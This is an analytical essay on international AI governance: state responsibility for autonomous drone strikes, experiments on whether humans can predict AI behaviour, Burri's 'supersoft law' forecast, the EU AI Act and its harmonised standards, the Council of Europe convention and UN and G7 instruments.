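This result is uncomfortable because the army wrote the profile that led the drone to the lorry. In that respect, the army influenced this death more directly than a supplier of rifles influences a shooting. A court might treat the target profile as a form of direction, but neither judgment decides whether it should.

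The case looks different again if the question is whether the militia controlled the drones themselves. It controlled the six-hour operation but not the strike on the lorry, which nobody foresaw. The answer depends on whether "operation" means the launch or the single strike. Lawyers disagree in the same way about meaningful human control, which the advocacy group Article 36 wanted over each individual attack.

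### Whether rules about people fit machines

The attribution tests exist because armed groups make their own decisions. The high threshold in *Nicaragua* protects states from answering for what other people chose to do, and a court can still try a group's members or commanders if the state is not responsible for the group's crimes. A drone is not a person, so there is little reason to give its users the same protection. If a state could escape responsibility because its weapon acted unpredictably, it would benefit from using unpredictable weapons.

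Scholars disagree about whether a state must have had direct and effective control over an autonomous machine to be responsible for the machine's actions. The view that such control is not required is more convincing when the state's own forces use the weapon. The expert group moved towards this view in 2022, when its report affirmed that states are also responsible for their wrongful acts involving these weapons. But attributing a strike to a state does not establish that the state broke the law. If its army took every required precaution and the drone still hit the wrong lorry, the strike may have been a tragic but lawful mistake.

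The tests also apply after the harm, when a court has to decide who is liable. They are less useful for designing weapons, because they do not specify how much time an operator needs to stop an attack.

Existing law is more helpful on the limits of delegation. A state that hands public powers such as running a prison to a private company remains responsible for how the company uses them. The Third Geneva Convention requires a commissioned officer to have immediate authority over every prisoner-of-war camp, so a state could not put software in charge of one. The rules on precautions in attack apply to the people who plan or decide on an attack. Each of these rules makes a person or a state answerable for a specific task, and none depends on a general theory of control. Lawmakers could write similar rules for AI without first agreeing on what "meaningful" control is.

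### How well people predict a machine

Burri later helped test whether people can control AI in practice. The study, *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), starts from the idea that supervisors can only know when to step in if they can predict when a system will fail.

The experiment took place in Zurich in June 2022 with 119 students. The participants first played thirty rounds of a video game in which they had to land a spaceship between two flags. On average they succeeded in about one round in ten. They then watched twenty recorded landings by an AI system and twenty by a human player. Each recording stopped after half to three quarters of the flight, and the participants earned money for predicting correctly whether the ship would land safely. Only some of them knew whether the AI system or the human was flying.

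| Recorded landing | AI flying: correct predictions | Human flying: correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful, participants knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed, participants knew who was flying | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful, participants did not know | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed, participants did not know | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The AI system was harder to predict in all four comparisons, by about nine percentage points overall. Since the gap also appeared when participants did not know who was flying, prejudice against machines cannot explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style. Human players usually steadied the ship above the landing area and then came down, while the AI system tended to land outside the flags and slide across the ground towards the middle.

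Sixty per cent of the recorded landings were successful, so someone who always answered "success" would have been right that often. The participants did slightly worse with the AI system. Although they did not know the success rate and got no feedback, this result still suggests that watching the AI fly gave them little useful information. They also did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who played the game better were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

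A soldier who supervised the same weapon for months would get feedback and might learn how it behaves. The AI in the experiment was a small network trained on one game, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that supervisors can judge their own control. An army that wants to show its control is meaningful should test its operators' predictions as well as ask whether they feel in charge.

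### Letting AI supervise people

Christen and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion. They distinguish between carrying out a task and overseeing it. A human or an AI system can do either, which gives four arrangements. Most proposals for human control have AI carry out the task and a human oversee it. They explore the reverse, in which a human decides and an AI system advises and can veto the decision.

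Christen and colleagues give the example of a drone that may be carrying a bomb towards a full stadium. A defence system can bring it down, but the bomb will probably explode wherever it falls. In the usual arrangement, the AI chooses a park, wrongly calculating that few people are there, and a hurried supervisor agrees. But a kindergarten is having its garden party there, and many children die. People blame the supervisor, who had almost no chance to spot the mistake. Christen and colleagues call such supervisors "moral scapegoats".

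In the reverse arrangement, the operator first looks at who is in danger and makes a choice. The AI intervenes if it detects stress or a clear error. In the example, it recommends the park, but the operator can still refuse and take responsibility for the choice. The main difference is the order of decisions, which matters because people easily accept a choice that a machine has already made.

This addresses the problem of blame well, but it may not improve the decision. An operator under pressure may give in to the AI's objection as readily as the supervisor accepted its first choice. The AI also has to be good at predicting human errors, which the landing experiment did not test. The AI has no real veto if the operator can always overrule it, and Christen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must decide when overruling is allowed.

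The arrangement is also too slow for some of the jobs that armies most want to automate, such as stopping a missile seconds before it hits a ship. When there is enough time, a human selects the target, so the system is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. A ban of the kind Burri predicted would probably not cover it, even if the operator nearly always followed the AI's recommendations.

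## Whether informal standards, not treaties, govern AI

Burri's last heading is "Supersoft Law Will Govern Artificial Intelligence". He does not define "supersoft law" in the abstract, but his later work suggests what he meant. Ordinary soft law usually comes from states or organisations they have set up. For example, governments negotiate and vote on UN General Assembly declarations. Supersoft law would lack even this connection to governments. Engineers' associations, companies, campaign groups and standards bodies write it without needing anyone's permission.

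Norms of this kind can develop faster than treaties because states do not have to negotiate and ratify them. The people who build AI also want guidance early. A company that must decide this month whether to sell a face-recognition product cannot wait ten years for a convention. In his 2022 chapter, Burri traces ethical norms on AI to this need and calls international law "notoriously slow" to meet it.

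### The early principles

The IEEE's charter, *Ethically Aligned Design*, grew out of a public initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that began in 2015. The 2019 edition has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Transparency, for example, means that people can always discover the basis of an AI system's decision. Burri co-wrote the last section, which covers law.

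The Asilomar principles of 2017 are much shorter. A group of AI professionals wrote them, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published them. The 23 principles are grouped under research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues, and range from research funding to AI that improves itself. One is that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. None explicitly mentions bias. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence also issued guidelines, which it wanted AI systems themselves to follow so that they could become something like members of society.

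Burri made his forecast just as informal AI standards were becoming common. Tech Monitor reports that researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 pieces of AI soft law from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of which dated from 2017 to 2019. So he was right that these norms would multiply. But the count does not measure compliance, and Burri noted that nobody outside the companies verified whether the companies kept to their own principles.

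### From an ethics document to a European proposal

In the 2022 chapter, Burri calls the spread of such norms "norm diffusion". Private groups work out ethical norms, national legislatures absorb them and make them binding, and international law arrives late, if at all. He describes the process as "bottom to bottom", in contrast to the conventional top-down picture. His main evidence is the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which he compares with the earlier ethics documents. The norm against bias shows how the comparison works:

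1. In January 2017, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, asked everyone who builds or uses algorithms to be aware of possible bias and the harm it can do. It also asked them to describe how they had collected their data. The IEEE's charter recommended assessing bias carefully and involving groups that might suffer from it.
2. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission included "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Its guidelines were still voluntary.
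3. In 2020, a Commission White Paper proposed a single law for all kinds of AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses.
4. In April 2021, Article 10 of the Commission's proposal turned the norm into a duty about data. Providers of high-risk systems would have to examine their data for possible bias, identify gaps, and use data that were relevant, representative, complete and free of errors.

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants and was trained on the past decisions of employers who mostly hired men. Under the 2017 principle, the firm should know that its software may favour men. Under Article 10, it would have to check its data for this bias, and an authority could act against it if it did not. The norm gained legal force but became narrower. The ethics documents aimed to prevent discrimination, while the proposal, as Burri points out, did not directly prohibit it and relied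 instead on good data management and transparency.

Burri finds similar matches for transparency (Article 13) and for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The rest of the proposal matches the ethics documents less closely. None of them had called for the comprehensive risk management system in Article 9, and the idea of grading duties by risk was largely missing too. Both are familiar from European product safety law. The ethics documents therefore seem to have supplied much of the content of the duties but little of the means for carrying them out.

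A resemblance also does not prove influence. Europe had laws against discrimination long before anyone wrote AI principles, and *European standardization in flux* (2026) traces the first call to regulate AI, by a member of the European Parliament, back more than forty years. Burri admits that diffusion has no clear line of cause and effect. Public institutions were also involved in the best-documented part of his story. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics in 2017 that pressed the Commission to legislate, and the Commission appointed the experts, so the process looks less independent of governments than the phrase "bottom to bottom" suggests.

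Burri observes that the norms stayed soft even after they entered the proposal. Article 9 required providers to reduce risks until they were "judged acceptable", but mostly left that judgment to the providers, who would also assess their own compliance in all but a few cases. Burri calls these obligations "soft duties".

In his account, international organisations were slower. When the OECD adopted its principles in 2019, the Commission's White Paper was already in the making, and the OECD text did not address bias. He gave international soft law some credit. A Council of Europe recommendation distinguished between high-risk and low-risk AI before the EU proposal did, and he thought worldwide instruments might spread AI norms across the global south and make them less Western. But he expected any treaty to "only re-enact a consensus established elsewhere".

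According to the 2017 heading, supersoft law will govern AI. The chapter makes a different claim, that informal norms succeed because legislatures turn them into binding law. This claim is safer because a strict AI statute could count in favour of norm diffusion, but would count against the heading on its most natural reading.

### The case for binding law

Other scholars wanted states to take the lead. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an international regulatory agency, arguing that global problems require global solutions. A more recent article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which a treaty would empower to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The basic argument is that AI crosses borders easily and that voluntary norms have no effect on a company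 or country that ignores them. The 2021 primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* adds that self-regulation may complement states' duty to protect human rights but should not replace it.

Defenders of soft law mostly reply that the alternative is not available. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, adapts Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* warns that a new international body with enforcement powers would be very hard to set up, partly because so much of the technology is proprietary. This is a good argument against waiting for such a body, but it does not show that voluntary norms are enough.

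Binding rules can also come from national laws with international effect. A Swiss government report treats these laws as one of five levels on which global AI rules are emerging, separate from international law and soft law. They can bind companies without agreement among almost 200 states. The most serious rival to supersoft law has turned out to be a law of this kind.

### A binding law that relies on standards

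The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. It applies directly in all member states and covers foreign companies that sell AI there. It bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Asilomar principles, by contrast, give nobody the power to demand answers from a company or fine it.

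The duties for high-risk systems, which Burri expected to matter most in practice, do not apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed the delay in 2025, one of its main reasons was that the technical standards were not ready.

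The standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. Article 10 in its final form, for instance, requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". A company is supposed to learn what this means for its own system from a "harmonised standard". The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write one, and committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft it. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Companies may use another method, but few will want to, because they would have to show by themselves that it is good enough.

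The AI Act partly confirms Burri's forecast if "supersoft law" means that private bodies work out what the rules require in practice. If the term means norms that govern without any state behind them, the Act refutes the forecast, at least for Europe. The first reading fits the 2017 abstract better, because the abstract uses the word "standardisation" for its subject. The legislature also postponed binding duties under the Act partly because private committees had not finished their work, which supports the same reading.

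The confirmation is only partial, though, because the standards get most of their force from the Act. The Commission can refuse a standard, and in some circumstances it can write binding "common specifications" instead. The EU's Court of Justice has also drawn harmonised standards closer to ordinary law. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish dispute about defective building material, it held that such a standard forms part of EU law, so the court can interpret it.

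*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a voluntary code as part of a country's regulation only if following the code creates a formal presumption of compliance with a binding duty already in force. Ethical charters like the IEEE's do not meet this test. A harmonised standard under the AI Act would meet it once the corresponding duty applies, so the postponement also delays the standards' legal effect.

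### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up this Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU and twenty states as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. By then only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

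The convention is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. It would then enter into force after a waiting period of at least three months. Even if four more signatories ratified this month, the convention would not bind anyone before April 2027.

The convention's content also fits Burri's prediction that a treaty would repeat what domestic law had already settled. Eunews reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen celebrated the EU's signing by saying, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act, so ratification mostly commits it to a law it already has. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors,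 while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

Switzerland has signed but not ratified the convention. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the government plans to have a draft implementing law ready by the end of 2026, along with non-binding measures such as self-declarations by companies and industry-led solutions. If this goes ahead, supersoft law will help implement a treaty. Burri's heading does not allow for that combination, but his account of soft duties comes close to it.

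### The United Nations and the G7

The other main international instruments are all soft law, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The UN's Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024. The General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments and others together, but neither can make binding rules.

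The G7, a group of large advanced economies, adopted a code of conduct in 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow it, using a format managed by the OECD. These reports make broken promises easier to notice, but companies are not legally required to publish them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes soft law as a venue where "a state that will not legislate can appear to govern".

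All this is closer to Burri's forecast than to a world governed by treaty, but much of it is ordinary soft law that governments negotiated. He seems to have underestimated how much governments would want to write such documents themselves. Uuk reports that the EU is now interested in a global AI deal. If one comes about, the EU will probably try to build it around its existing rules, as it did with the convention.

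### Objections to governing through standards

Critics of standards worry first about legitimacy, because some technical questions are really political. For example, when an unelected committee decides how much the error rates of recruitment software may differ between men and women, it makes a choice about fairness. Walter Johnson and Diana Bowman are more optimistic. According to the IEEE magazine's *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2021), they argue that standards are the future of international AI governance, and that bodies that bring many parties together can generally ease concerns about legitimacy and participation.

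The reply depends on who can afford to take part. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and a large AI company can pay several engineers to attend, while a small charity may struggle to send one person. The company can benefit from this without acting in bad faith, because its engineers will naturally propose methods they already use. The EU makes some room for other views. The AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one to represent commercial interests and the other non-commercial ones. But the forum advises on the Act and does not write the standards.

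Access is also a problem because standards bodies usually hold copyright in their standards and sell them. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not refuse two non-profit groups access to four harmonised standards, because the public has an overriding interest in knowing the law. Publication lets outsiders criticise a standard but does not give them a vote on it.

Norms are hardest to enforce when no statute backs them. A company can drop its own AI principles whenever they become expensive. The AI Act improves on this, but Burri doubted whether people harmed by AI could sue a provider for breaking duties that are mainly procedural. If the recruitment firm followed every step of a standard and its software still rejected qualified women, the standard might help the firm defend itself under the AI Act, and the women would probably do better to rely on older laws against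 discrimination. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) examines the related risk that standards and other flexible parts of the Act make the law less predictable.

### Figueroa's case against international law

Burri thought that international law was too slow for AI. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it also targets the wrong actors. Treaties place duties on states, but a handful of corporations hold much of the power over AI, and some have more resources than the countries they operate in. Domestic law strengthens their position, since contract law supports their terms of service and intellectual property law protects their secrets. In Figueroa's view, the Council of Europe's convention changes none of this because it restates familiar principles such as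 dignity and transparency without adding any new mechanism.

He is particularly concerned about poorer countries. A company may have workers label data in one country, test its system in another and sell it in a third, and a government with few experts can do little about the part that takes place in its own country. Figueroa mentions the Kenyan content moderators who worked for OpenAI through an outside firm. A treaty that requires every state to supervise AI does not give Kenya the staff to do it.

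This is a strong criticism of the convention, but less so of international law as a whole. States can use treaties to make companies comply, and the EU's declaration shows how, even if it adds little to the EU's own law. A treaty could also do more than the convention does, such as fund regulators in poorer countries or require states to share evidence about a company. When a supply chain is spread over three countries, none of them can supervise it alone, so they have a reason to cooperate.

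Figueroa's argument also offers little support for supersoft law. If treaties are flawed because they leave corporate power unchecked, norms that corporations help write are likely to be worse. A small country has a vote in the General Assembly, but it may have no expert present when engineers settle a standard. Figueroa himself concludes that international law will be part of the solution.
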